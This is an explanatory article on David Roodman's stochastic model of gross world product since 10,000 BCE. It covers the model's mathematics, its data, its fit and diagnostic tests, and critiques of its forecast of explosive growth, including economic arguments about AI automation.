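# David Roodman's stochastic model of world economic growth since 10,000 BCE

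## Growth that speeds up as the economy gets larger

David Roodman's model describes world output since 10,000 BCE with an equation that includes a random element. In the model, the economy's percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published the model in June 2020. He fitted it to estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, measured in inflation-adjusted 1990 dollars. When the fitted equation is run forward from 2019, GWP reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047.

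Roodman introduced the model to general readers in a post, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He called the future that the model predicts impossible, and took the prediction as a sign that the human system is unstable, prone to surge or to collapse. A companion paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives the mathematics and contrasts the long record of growth with a common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century.

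The paper has circulated under more than one date. Roodman invited comments on a draft when the post came out, and a July 2020 version was titled "Superexponential". The paper appeared on the open preprint repository arXiv in May 2026, and one economics index now lists it as Roodman (2026). Its title page is still dated June 15, 2020, and its data end in 2019.

### The growth equation

Economists usually describe growth as exponential. A quantity that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts at a billion dollars or a trillion. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. By Roodman's estimates, world output took more than 6,000 years to double after 10,000 BCE, nearly 1,100 years after 1 CE, and 19 years after 2000.

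The simplest equation with this property is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is output, t is time in years, and s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The exponent B is the scale effect: it determines how strongly the growth rate rises with the level of output. If B is zero, the rate is always s and growth is exponential. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Growth of this kind, with B above zero, is hyperbolic.

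To solve the equation, replace y with x = y^(−B), a quantity that shrinks as output grows. The rate of change of x works out to −sB, which is constant, so x falls in a straight line from its starting value, y0^(−B). Turning x back into y gives the path of output:

y(t) = (y0^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

When x reaches zero, y is infinite. That happens at time

t = y0^(−B)/(sB)

which is the date of the explosion, or finite-time singularity.

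An economy with a starting output of 1, s = 0.01 and B = 1 initially grows at 1% a year and, according to the formula, explodes after 100 years. Output reaches 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75, and 8 after 87.5 years, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. An exponential economy that also started at 1% growth would reach only about 2.7 by year 100.

Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one only when B = 1. In general it takes 2^(−B) times as long, which is less than one for any B above zero. The doubling times then form a geometric series with a finite sum, so the economy doubles infinitely many times in a finite period. A small B only delays the explosion, which comes after 200 years for the same economy if B is 0.5 and after 1,000 years if B is 0.1.

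Growth can keep accelerating, however, without reaching infinity at any date. Roodman points to a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which population and technology can grow this way. The explosion to infinity comes from assuming that the growth rate rises as a power of the economy's size.

### Earlier models of accelerating growth

Researchers first applied this equation to population. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. In Roodman's retelling, they began by observing that exponential growth requires no contact between people. Two villages that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% a year when counted together. But people compete for land and food, which slows growth as numbers rise, and they copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. The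 three researchers supposed that for humans the second effect is stronger.

They fitted the resulting equation to twenty-four estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the best-fitting exponent was about 1. In the fitted equation, population goes to infinity in late 2026. Roodman thinks they offered the date tongue in cheek, because they chose a Friday the 13th.

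World population stayed ahead of the predicted curve for several decades. Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds population ahead of the curve as late as 1994. It fell below the curve around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model. Roodman notes that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

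The forecast date, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed. The 1960 formula gives a population of well over 20 billion for 2019. The actual figure in Roodman's series, which uses United Nations data for its last years, is 7.62 billion, and the population was growing by about 1% a year. Even if that rate had held, the total on the forecast date would have been only about 8.2 billion. The formula closely fit nearly two thousand years of data but did not predict the worldwide fall in birth rates.

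The 1960 article gave no economic reason for growth to accelerate. The economist Michael Kremer offered one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two old ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that when an invention raises income per person above a subsistence level, population grows until income falls back to that level. Over the long run, population can therefore grow only as fast as technology allows. The second idea is that more people means more inventors. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, and everyone can use an invention without using it up, a world with twice the people makes technical progress at twice the rate. Together, the two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the equation above with B = 1.

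Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BCE. Across 37 intervals, each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires. He also estimated the exponent, B in Roodman's notation, at 1.03, or 1.22 using only data up to 1960.

Ancient population figures are rough, but random error in them would tend to hide the pattern. If an estimate for an early date is too low, growth from that date to the next looks too high, so small populations appear to grow fast. Kremer also found that among societies with no technological contact with one another, those with more land, and hence more people to begin with, made faster technical progress.

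Kremer's fuller model also avoids predicting an infinite population. In it, population takes time to adjust to each new invention, so income per person rises slowly. Beyond a certain income, families have fewer children and population growth declines. The decline in population growth over the past half-century is therefore much stronger evidence against von Foerster's extrapolation than against Kremer's account of the preceding millennia.

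Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modeled output instead of population. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) treats history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Most of his data came from the economic historian Brad DeLong's (1998) estimates of world output. In Hanson's preferred version, the economy doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The last figure is shorter than any doubling time on record because, in his fit, the transition to industry is still under way. If the next mode outpaced industry by as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors, output would double about every two weeks.

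Hanson also fitted a hyperbola for comparison. It reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, against 1.7% for his preferred version. But his version had an advantage, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs no more than three. Using exponential modes doesn't rule out infinity either. Roodman observes that an endless series of ever-faster modes would also reach it. Researchers still disagree about whether growth came in such episodes or along one accelerating curve.

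### How Roodman built the output series

Roodman followed Hanson in modelling output rather than population. He considered output a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate, which he saw as central to economic history. Output also suits an equation with a single variable, because it can plausibly drive its own growth when a society reinvests part of it in the things that make it productive. An equation in population alone leaves out everything economic.

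Roodman preferred to begin in 10,000 BCE, although estimates go back a million years. The older estimates are especially conjectural, and language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, probably changed the growth process. Before language, a technique such as handaxe making may have spread no faster than its inventors' descendants.

GWP is population multiplied by output per person, and Roodman assembled data on the two separately. For population from 10,000 BCE to 1400, he used the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who relied on ancient censuses where they existed and otherwise on archaeology. For 1500 to 2010, he used figures from the economist Angus Maddison, whose reconstructions dominate this field, and for later years he used United Nations data.

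Maddison is also the main source for output per person. His estimates are in "international" dollars, which, as DeLong explains, compare countries by what money buys in each one rather than by market exchange rates. The estimates cover the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and become more frequent afterwards. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumed $400 per person, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. With a population of four million, that gives a total output of $1.6 billion, the first entry in the series.

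Roodman interpolated between these anchor dates by assuming that the logarithm of income rose in proportion to the logarithm of population. World population grew from 265 million in 1000 to 438 million in 1500, and Maddison estimates that income rose from $453 to $625 over the same period. By 1200, population had reached 360 million, about 61% of the total increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying the same percentage to the logarithmic increase in income gives $551 for 1200.

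Some rows of the result follow, with the average growth rate that they imply.

| Year | Population (millions) | GWP per person (1990 $) | GWP (billions of 1990 $) | Average GWP growth until next row (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | 0.005 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.02 | 0.07 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 | 0.04 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.17 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.31 |
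| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 1.4 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 1.8 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 3.9 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | 6,057 | 36,806 | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | |

Growth has clearly accelerated, but not in every period. It was slower in the first millennium CE than in the five thousand years before, and slightly slower after 2000 than in the previous half-century.

The table's early figures for income per person are mostly assumed. They rise only from $400 to $467 in ten thousand years, and Roodman had no measurements for the dates in between. The acceleration in GWP before 1 CE therefore comes almost entirely from accelerating population growth, and the early rows add little to what Kremer already had.

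The interpolation can also get the direction of change wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the same land. But in Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, simply because population fell. He acknowledged the problem.

Roodman could have used DeLong's series, but he distrusted two steps in it. DeLong inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship that held between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, when incomes were already rising above subsistence. He also added an extra fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman left this adjustment out, objecting that goods had also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure.

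Published estimates of past world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but they are largely copied and adjusted from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. Roodman took his margins of error from a database that climate modellers use: 1% either way for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE. When he fitted the model, he gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of the newest.

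## The stochastic model and its fit to world output

### Why the model includes randomness

The hyperbolic equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) gives one smooth path from any starting point. Actual output has departed from any such path, during the fall of Rome, the Black Death, the industrial takeoff and two world wars. Roodman wanted an equation that includes such shocks in the growth process itself, so that he could estimate how likely different outcomes are as well as the typical one.

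Kremer's regression on population had allowed for chance in a limited way, modelling the average growth rate between two population estimates as a function of the starting population plus a random error. If this formula holds for every five-year interval and a plague strikes early in a decade, population is smaller by the decade's midpoint. Because growth depends on population, the next five years bring slower growth too. A formula for ten-year growth would have to include this effect, but Kremer's method applies the same simple formula to intervals of every length, so its assumptions about short intervals contradict those about long ones. Roodman thought it plausible that the method therefore underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes.

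An equation in continuous time avoids the contradiction. It specifies what happens in each instant, and the distribution of outcomes over a decade or a millennium follows from that. It also suits the unevenly spaced GWP series, in which the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and those for 2010 and 2019 are nine years apart.

There was a further attraction. Roodman hoped that randomness would soften the prediction of infinite output, by making an explosion possible but not inevitable.

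### The equation and its link to finance

The model is a diffusion, meaning that output changes continuously under a systematic drift and random shocks:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dY is the change in GWP over a very short time dt. The first term, s·Y^(1+B), is the simple equation's hyperbolic growth, which comes from reinvested output. The second term, δ·Y, adds growth or decline at a fixed percentage rate, however large the economy is. A negative δ represents depreciation, such as the loss of skills and knowledge.

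The shocks come from dW, the change in a Wiener process, which is a continuous random walk whose steps are independent of one another and whose variance after t years is t. The factor in front of dW sets the size of the shocks. Dividing the equation by Y gives the economy's growth rate, which averages s·Y^B + δ. The shocks add noise to annual growth with a standard deviation of about σ·Y^(B/2).

Because growth depends on the current level of output, a lucky shock raises later growth as well. Roodman imagines that in a simulated history that takes off early, someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner, and that invention led to more and more breakthroughs.

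The substitution that solves the simple equation also works here. Replacing Y with X = Y^(−B) gives

dX = (bX + c)dt + √(2aX)·dW

where a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2. With no noise and no depreciation, only −Bs remains, and X falls in a straight line as before. The noise adds a positive amount to c. The reason is that Y^(−B) is a convex curve, so a fall in Y raises X by more than an equal rise in Y lowers it. Random movement therefore pushes X up on average and slightly delays the explosion.

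The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951. Finance economists know it as the Cox-Ingersoll-Ross process and use it to model interest rates. In their version c is positive, which pushes the interest rate away from zero. In the fit to GWP, c is negative, so X drifts towards zero. When X reaches zero, output is infinite. Roodman tried two rules for what happens next, one in which X bounces back and one in which it stays at zero permanently. The second rule fitted better in every sample.

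Feller's solution gives an exact formula for the probability of any later level of output, given the current level. Roodman used this formula to estimate the model by maximum likelihood. He calculated how probable each observation was, given the one before it, and chose the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the whole series most probable.

The substitution works only if the same B governs both average growth and the noise. When B is positive, for example, the model cannot represent growth that became faster but steadier as the economy expanded. Roodman warned that this constraint may cause the model to misjudge how random economic history has been.

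### The preferred fit

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the GWP series and mildly preferred one with 35 observations, starting in 10,000 BCE. Although annual figures exist after 1950, this version uses only one per decade, plus 2019, because he was concerned that annual output fluctuates around a trend. When output is above trend, growth slows as the economy returns to it, which would make the scale effect look weaker than it is.

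In this fit, B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. The growth rate therefore doubles each time output grows about 3.5-fold, and without noise each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. The estimate of s is 1.47×10^−4, with output in billions of dollars, and σ is 4.57×10^−3. The estimate of δ is −3.37×10^−5, with a standard error nearly four times as large, so there is no clear evidence of depreciation. Roodman also fitted a version with s set to zero, which allows only exponential growth, but a statistical test decisively rejected it.

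For histories starting from 2019 output, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The standard error reflects uncertainty in estimating the median from the data, and the randomness of history adds a separate spread. With the parameters held at their best estimates, Roodman's formula implies that 90% of these histories explode between about 2039 and 2059.

Even with randomness included, the estimated probability that output never explodes, starting from 2019, is about 10^−69. In the fitted equation, depreciation outweighs growth on average only when output is below about $0.07 billion. That is about a millionth of world output in 2019, and roughly what 170,000 people would produce at subsistence.

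For a history starting in 10,000 BCE, Roodman's post gives the chance of no eventual explosion as 1 in 100 million, while the paper gives it as 1.63×10^−10, or about 1 in 6 billion. The paper's estimate is the one to use. The post's figure is close to the paper's standard error for this estimate.

Roodman also used simulation to compare maximum likelihood with least squares, the method behind Kremer's regression. He generated 10,000 artificial histories from the fitted equation, so the true value of B was known to be 0.552. Each began with output of $1.6 billion and ran until output reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. He sampled each history at intervals proportional to those in the real data and estimated B by both methods.

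The least-squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 and were on average 0.019 too high. The maximum-likelihood estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 and almost no bias. Least squares produced an estimate in 98.8% of cases, and maximum likelihood in 97.1%. Roodman noted that the design of the comparison favours maximum likelihood, because the artificial data came from the equation that the method assumes. The comparison therefore measures the gain in precision if the equation is right, without testing the equation itself.

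### The growth rates that the fit implies

The fitted parameters give an average growth rate for any level of output. GWP in 2019 was $73,640 billion. Raising 73,640 to the power 0.552 gives about 486, and multiplying by s gives 0.071, or 7.1% a year. Depreciation subtracts only 0.003 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for other dates and compares the results with growth in Roodman's series.

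| Year | GWP (billions of 1990 $) | Growth rate implied by the fit (% a year) | Actual average growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | 78.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 (1–1000) |
| 1820 | 741 | 0.56 | 0.84 (1820–1870) |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 1.7 | 4.7 (1950–1960) |
| 1980 | 20,026 | 3.5 | 3.1 (1980–1990) |
| 2000 | 36,806 | 4.9 | 3.9 (2000–2010) |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 7.1 | 2.9 (2018–2019) |

Growth in the 1950s was nearly three times the rate that the fit implies for 1950, but by 2019 it was less than half the implied rate. The implied rate depends only on the level of output, so it kept rising as output grew, and two decades of growth below 4% cannot directly pull the forecast down. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson later cited the 7% figure in his case against the forecast.

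The same numbers give an explosion date for the equation without noise. Depreciation is negligible, so the time remaining is approximately Y^(−B)/(sB), which is 1/(486 × 0.000147 × 0.552), or about 25 years. That puts the explosion in 2044, close to the stochastic model's median of 2047. The noise accounts for the difference, because its contribution to c slows the average fall of X by about 11% and so lengthens the time remaining to about 28 years.

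The fitted noise is harder to reconcile with recent experience. The standard deviation of annual growth, σ·Y^(B/2), is about 1.5 percentage points in 1 CE and 10 percentage points in 2019. If that were right, growth of −3% or 17% would be unremarkable today, but in Roodman's annual figures since 1950, growth has never been below −0.7% or above 7.3%. In the equation, noise must increase with output, whereas the modern world economy has been both large and steady. Noise of this size could easily produce slow growth, so slow growth is only weak evidence against the model.

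### Other samples and other data

The choice of sample changes the forecast by decades. Roodman reported these results for the four versions of the series, with standard errors in brackets.

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | Scale effect B | Median explosion, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | One per decade (preferred) | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14 years) |
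| 1 million BCE | One per decade | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7 years) |
| 1 million BCE | Annual | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9 years) |

Using annual data makes the median date 26 years later in the shorter series and 19 years later in the longer one. Adding the oldest observations makes it 6 to 13 years earlier. How the model treats the past seven decades therefore affects the date more than whether it includes 990,000 years of prehistory. Roodman's reason for preferring data by decade concerns how economies fluctuate after 1950, and a different judgement about those fluctuations would move the headline date well into the second half of the century.

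The longer series also exposes a weakness in the equation. When Roodman fitted it to all the data since 1 million BCE, the estimated chance that humanity's output would never take off was 97.8%. Of 99 simulated histories, 98 decayed. He saw two possible explanations. The model might be roughly right and humanity lucky, in which case only the lucky histories contain anyone to write about them. Or the model might leave out something substantial, which he thought it surely did. An equation with one variable cannot represent how population adjusts to keep income near subsistence, and one set of parameters probably cannot cover the time both before and after language.

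Errors in the ancient data have less effect on the date. To test this, Roodman lowered every observation in proportion to its uncertainty, dividing the figure for 10,000 BCE by about 2.7 and barely changing the modern ones. B fell to 0.492 and the median moved to 2050. Raising the observations in the same way gave a B of 0.616 and a median of 2043. These tests cover early figures that are all too high or all too low, but not errors that distort the shape of the early series, such as a rise in income that scholars have placed in the wrong millennium.

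To test the model on a differently shaped series, Roodman fit it to DeLong's estimates, which end in 2000. For a fair comparison, he also cut his own series off in 2000. His series then gave a B of 0.595 and a median explosion year of 2031, while DeLong's gave 0.517 and 2022. Both series show acceleration, so it does not depend on Roodman's method of filling gaps in the income data. Adding data through 2019 to Roodman's series moved the median explosion 16 years later, to 2047, which was 28 years after the end of the data instead of 31.

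Roodman also fitted the equation to series that suit it less well than GWP. For world population, he estimated B at 0.558, about half of Kremer's estimate, and the median explosion year at 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. He attributed the late date to the worldwide fall in birth rates.

For GWP per person, which was nearly flat for millennia and then rose suddenly, Roodman estimated B at 1.70 and the median explosion year at 2028. He also fit the model to income per person in France, which he used to represent the most advanced economies, and estimated B at 0.95 and the median explosion year at 2065. Both fits fail badly as accounts of the past. In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, the median history explodes before 6600 BCE.

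### How well the model fits its own data

Roodman used the preferred fit to simulate 10,000 histories from 10,000 BCE and found that actual GWP stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In the post, he called the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen. But the simulated histories vary so widely that staying near the middle is not a demanding test. In a sample of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. Roodman also estimated the parameters from the same GWP series he was comparing with the simulations.

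A stricter test checks the model one observation at a time. From each observation, the model produces a probability distribution for the next, and the actual value falls at some percentile of that distribution. If the model is correct, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and knowing one should not help predict the next.

The preferred fit passes the test for evenness (p = 0.49), though Roodman cautioned that 35 observations may be too few to detect a problem. It fails the test for independence (p = 0.007) because high percentiles tend to follow high ones and low percentiles tend to follow low ones. The percentiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fall with every observation from 1960 on. Both fits that use annual data after 1950 fail both tests.

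Those percentiles come from a fit to the whole series, including the observations being tested, so Roodman repeated the exercise, fitting the model each time only to the data before the observation in question. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the earlier fast growth. In the paper he described output since 1960 as low, while in the post he pointed to the four observations since 1990 as low.

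Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest. The runs of errors are also evidence against a basic assumption of the equation, that the past affects future growth only through the current level of output. When output has recently grown faster or slower than the model implies, it has tended to keep doing so. A forecast from 2019 that leaves out the preceding decades of slow growth is therefore likely to be too high in the near term.

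The standard error of 8 years and the probability of 10^−69 reflect none of this. When Roodman simulated the future, he included the random shocks in the equation and the uncertainty about its parameters, but he assumed that the equation has the right form, and both figures hold only if it does. If there is even a 1% chance that growth will follow some other rule under which output never explodes, the chance of no explosion is at least 1%, or about 10^67 times the model's estimate.

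## The economic theory behind the model and Roodman's reading of infinity

### Why reinvestment makes growth accelerate

A good fit to the past is not in itself a reason to expect the same curve in the future, but Roodman argued that his equation also has a basis in economic theory. It is a special case of models economists have used since the 1950s, one where every input to production grows through reinvested output.

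These models contain a production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to its inputs. In the illustrative economy of Roodman's paper, it is

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

where Y is output, A is technology (the knowledge of how to make things), K is capital such as factories and machines, P is population, which stands for labour, and H is human capital, meaning skills and education. R is natural resources, which he at first holds constant. An exponent of 0.3 means that 1% more of an input raises output by about 0.3%.

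The exponents on everything except technology add up to 1, so doubling the people, machines, skills and resources doubles output, much as building a second copy of every workplace would. Technology does not have to double, because any number of workplaces can use the same design at once. If technology doubles too, each workplace also becomes twice as productive, and output quadruples.

Roodman then assumes that society reinvests part of its output in every input, including technology and population. The amount y of each input changes according to

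dy/dt = s·A^φ·Y + δ·y

Here s is how much each unit of output adds to the input, δ is depreciation, and φ describes how advances in technology change the return on investment. For population, investment means the food and shelter that keep people alive, and depreciation means deaths.

Roodman illustrates the result in his post with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, human capital and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times the output to reinvest, the next generation adds four units to each input, bringing each to six. Output rises to 6 × 6, or 36. The table extends the example by a generation and adds a version in which technology never improves.

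| Generation | Amount of each input | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

When technology improves, output multiplies by 4, then by 9, then by 49. When it doesn't, output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The acceleration can take a long time to show. Roodman simulated the full model from a Stone Age start, with population at 1 and the other inputs much lower. When those inputs started at 0.03117, the economy barely changed for centuries and then exploded around 1800. When they started at 0.03107, depreciation outweighed investment and the economy never took off.

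In an explosion, the inputs all go to infinity at the same time, and as that time approaches, each comes to follow an equation like the single-variable one. Roodman used this to help justify modelling gross world product (GWP) alone.

### How Solow's model produces steady growth

The standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, has a similar production function but does not explode, because Solow made technology and labour exogenous, meaning that they grow at rates set outside the model. Only capital, and in some versions human capital, grows through reinvestment.

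Capital alone cannot keep growth accelerating, because each additional machine adds less output when labour and technology are fixed. Suppose that output is A·K^(1/3)·L^(2/3), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour, and that technology and labour each grow by 1% a year. Output growth then settles at 2.5% a year. If capital temporarily grows faster than that, it outpaces output, so investment falls relative to the capital stock and capital growth slows.

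Solow made this choice because it left the causes of technical progress for later research and matched the fairly steady growth of income per person in industrial countries. He also joked about the alternative, saying that a quantity might eventually pass any limit, but that passing every limit "before Christmas" was another matter. Roodman objected that the model's steady growth comes from assuming steady growth in technology and labour. He thought that over thousands of years both must depend on how much an economy produces.

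Once every input depends on output, growth can stay constant and positive only if the parameters satisfy an exact equality, and any deviation leads to acceleration or decline. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found the same problem in much of growth theory. He found one recent model that avoids it, in which new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly, but he thought some of its implications were implausible.

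### Whether research pays well enough

Acceleration also depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which φ measures in the equation for technology. When φ is zero, a unit of output spent on research always adds the same amount of technology. When φ is −0.5, the value Roodman chose for illustration, that unit adds half as much once technology has quadrupled.

Roodman derived a condition for instability, meaning that a small push away from a constant level of output grows instead of fading. In his illustrative economy, the condition reduces to

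φ + r·(1 − φ) > 0

where r is the sum of the exponents on the inputs other than technology that grow through reinvestment. Capital, population and human capital give r = 0.9, so the economy is unstable as long as φ is above −9. At −9, each doubling of technology would make further progress 512 times as expensive.

The best-known evidence that ideas are becoming harder to find comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who compared American research effort with productivity growth between 1930 and 2015. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. In Roodman's model the input to research is output rather than labour, so he adjusted the spending for consumer prices instead, and estimated φ at about −3. At that value, each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as expensive, but the economy is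 still unstable by a wide margin.

The condition establishes only that growth accelerates, however, and not how fast. Roodman also derived an approximate link between φ and the scale effect B, for an economy with constant returns to the other inputs:

φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

A φ of −3 corresponds to a B of about 0.15, far below Roodman's estimate of 0.552 from GWP. Without noise, an economy now growing at 3% a year would reach infinity in about 60 years if B were 0.552 and in about 220 years if B were 0.15.

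Applying the formula in reverse to his estimate of B gives a φ of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. That would mean research has had roughly constant returns over the past 12,000 years. Roodman accepted that ideas may have become harder to find in the last half-century, but saw no clear trend over the longer period. The near date of 2047 therefore depends on returns much better than those in the recent American data.

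### Whether more output still produces more people

The model also assumes that extra output increases the population. Davidson accepts this for most of history, when food was scarce, but argues that it stopped being true in developed countries around 1880. Since then, people have had fewer children as they have become richer. More ideas still bring more output, but the output makes people richer instead of more numerous, so it no longer increases the number of inventors.

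Roodman's model makes some allowance for falling fertility. As technology advances, a unit of output adds fewer people and more human capital, to represent parents who have fewer children and invest more in each. But the effect is weak. When technology doubles, a unit of output adds only 7% fewer people, so a richer economy still has a faster-growing population. The world's actual fertility rate fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

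Roodman's own condition shows how much depends on this assumption. If population grows at a rate set outside the model, only capital and human capital count towards r, which falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Leaving aside technology's small effect on investment in skills, the threshold for φ then moves from −9 to −1.5, which puts the estimate of −3 on the stable side. With that estimate and population growth of 1% a year, output growth in the illustrative economy settles at 2% a year. If the population stops growing, output eventually stops growing too.

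With Roodman's illustrative value of −0.5, the economy would explode even without the link from output to population. Davidson's objection therefore depends on the evidence that research has become much less productive. He considered whether diminishing returns alone might have ended the acceleration, but concluded that the fall in fertility mattered more.

In semi-endogenous growth models, research drives technology with diminishing returns, so steady growth requires a steadily growing number of researchers. Charles Jones combined this idea with changing fertility in a 2001 model that covers the whole historical record. It has the same feedback between population and ideas as Kremer's model, and growth stops accelerating once incomes are high enough for fertility to fall. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, which presents the model, Jones also gives better institutions for promoting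 innovation a central role in the industrial takeoff.

Jones's model thus explains both the early acceleration and the later steady growth, whereas Roodman's equation explains only the acceleration well. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth. The United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so he took semi-endogenous theory to imply that income growth will slow too, unless something makes up for the slower growth in the number of researchers.

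Roodman had raised a difficulty for this explanation a year earlier. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person has grown fairly steadily since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year. If population growth determines the rate of progress, a fourfold fall should have visibly slowed income growth.

Semi-endogenous theory can explain this, because technology depends on the number of researchers. That number grew much faster than the population as a larger share of people went into research, and American firms could also use ideas from abroad. But the theory explains the end of acceleration better than the constant growth that followed, which it makes partly a coincidence. The rising share of researchers happened to offset slowing population growth, and this offset is temporary because the share cannot rise above 100%.

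### How AI could restore the feedback

If machines could do all the work people do, an economy could again turn output into workers. Davidson describes a case in which AI-controlled robots replace human labour at lower cost. Total labour is then the number of people plus robots, and a society can invest in robots as it does in any other equipment. In Roodman's illustrative economy, r would return to 0.9 and the threshold for φ to −9.

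The effect of automation on growth depends on which work machines take over. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) examines a semi-endogenous economy with a fixed population. If machines can substitute for people in both production and research, growth becomes hyperbolic no matter how steeply the returns to research diminish. Natural resources do not prevent this in the near term, because they account for less than 5% of income.

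If machines replace only researchers, the outcome is less certain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives it from Jones's equation for research by replacing human labour with AI labour, which is the amount of computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A with which AI uses it:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

In this equation, δ is a positive constant, λ measures how much additional researchers speed up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Even if computing power stays constant, growth is hyperbolic when λ is greater than β, because more efficient AI supplies more research labour, which improves efficiency further.

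Bloom and his colleagues estimate that the ratio of λ to β is about one third for the American economy as a whole, which is too low for automated research alone to cause an explosion. Trammell and Korinek report much higher ratios for the technologies behind AI. They put the ratio at about 5 for semiconductors, if that industry has not benefited from progress elsewhere, and above 1 for the efficiency of AI software.

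According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), there is also a financial link, because more capable AI raises output, or an AI company's revenue, which pays for more computing power and so for better AI. Roodman's model has the same reinvestment, with people in place of computers.

None of this follows if automation is only partial, because a few essential tasks that only people can do, or that people want other people to do, could hold back the whole economy. Davidson still gave a probability of more than one third that AI able to replace human workers would lead to explosive growth, which he defines as GWP growth above 30% a year.

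### What Roodman took infinity to mean

Roodman considered the simple possibility that the best model of the past is the wrong model for the future, perhaps because technology can advance only so far. But he preferred the reading of Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities are "not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". On this reading, a singularity marks the point where a model stops applying because something it leaves out has become important. Roodman compared this to classical physics, which works well at everyday speeds but fails near the speed of light. He identified three things that his model leaves out.

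One is the time it takes to develop and adopt inventions. In the equations, innovations arrive in infinitely small steps and spread around the world instantly. An economy that moves in steps of finite length never reaches infinity, just as the 1, 4, 36 example only produces larger numbers. Roodman thought the approximation might be adequate for growth of 1% a year but not for growth of 1% an hour. Such delays rule out infinite output, but not an enormous increase.

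The model also fixes the rules by which people divide output between consumption and investment, and people in it never foresee a change or respond to one. This simplification does little harm when an economy is near a steady state, but it matters much more when output is soaring or collapsing, because people would then have strong reasons to act differently.

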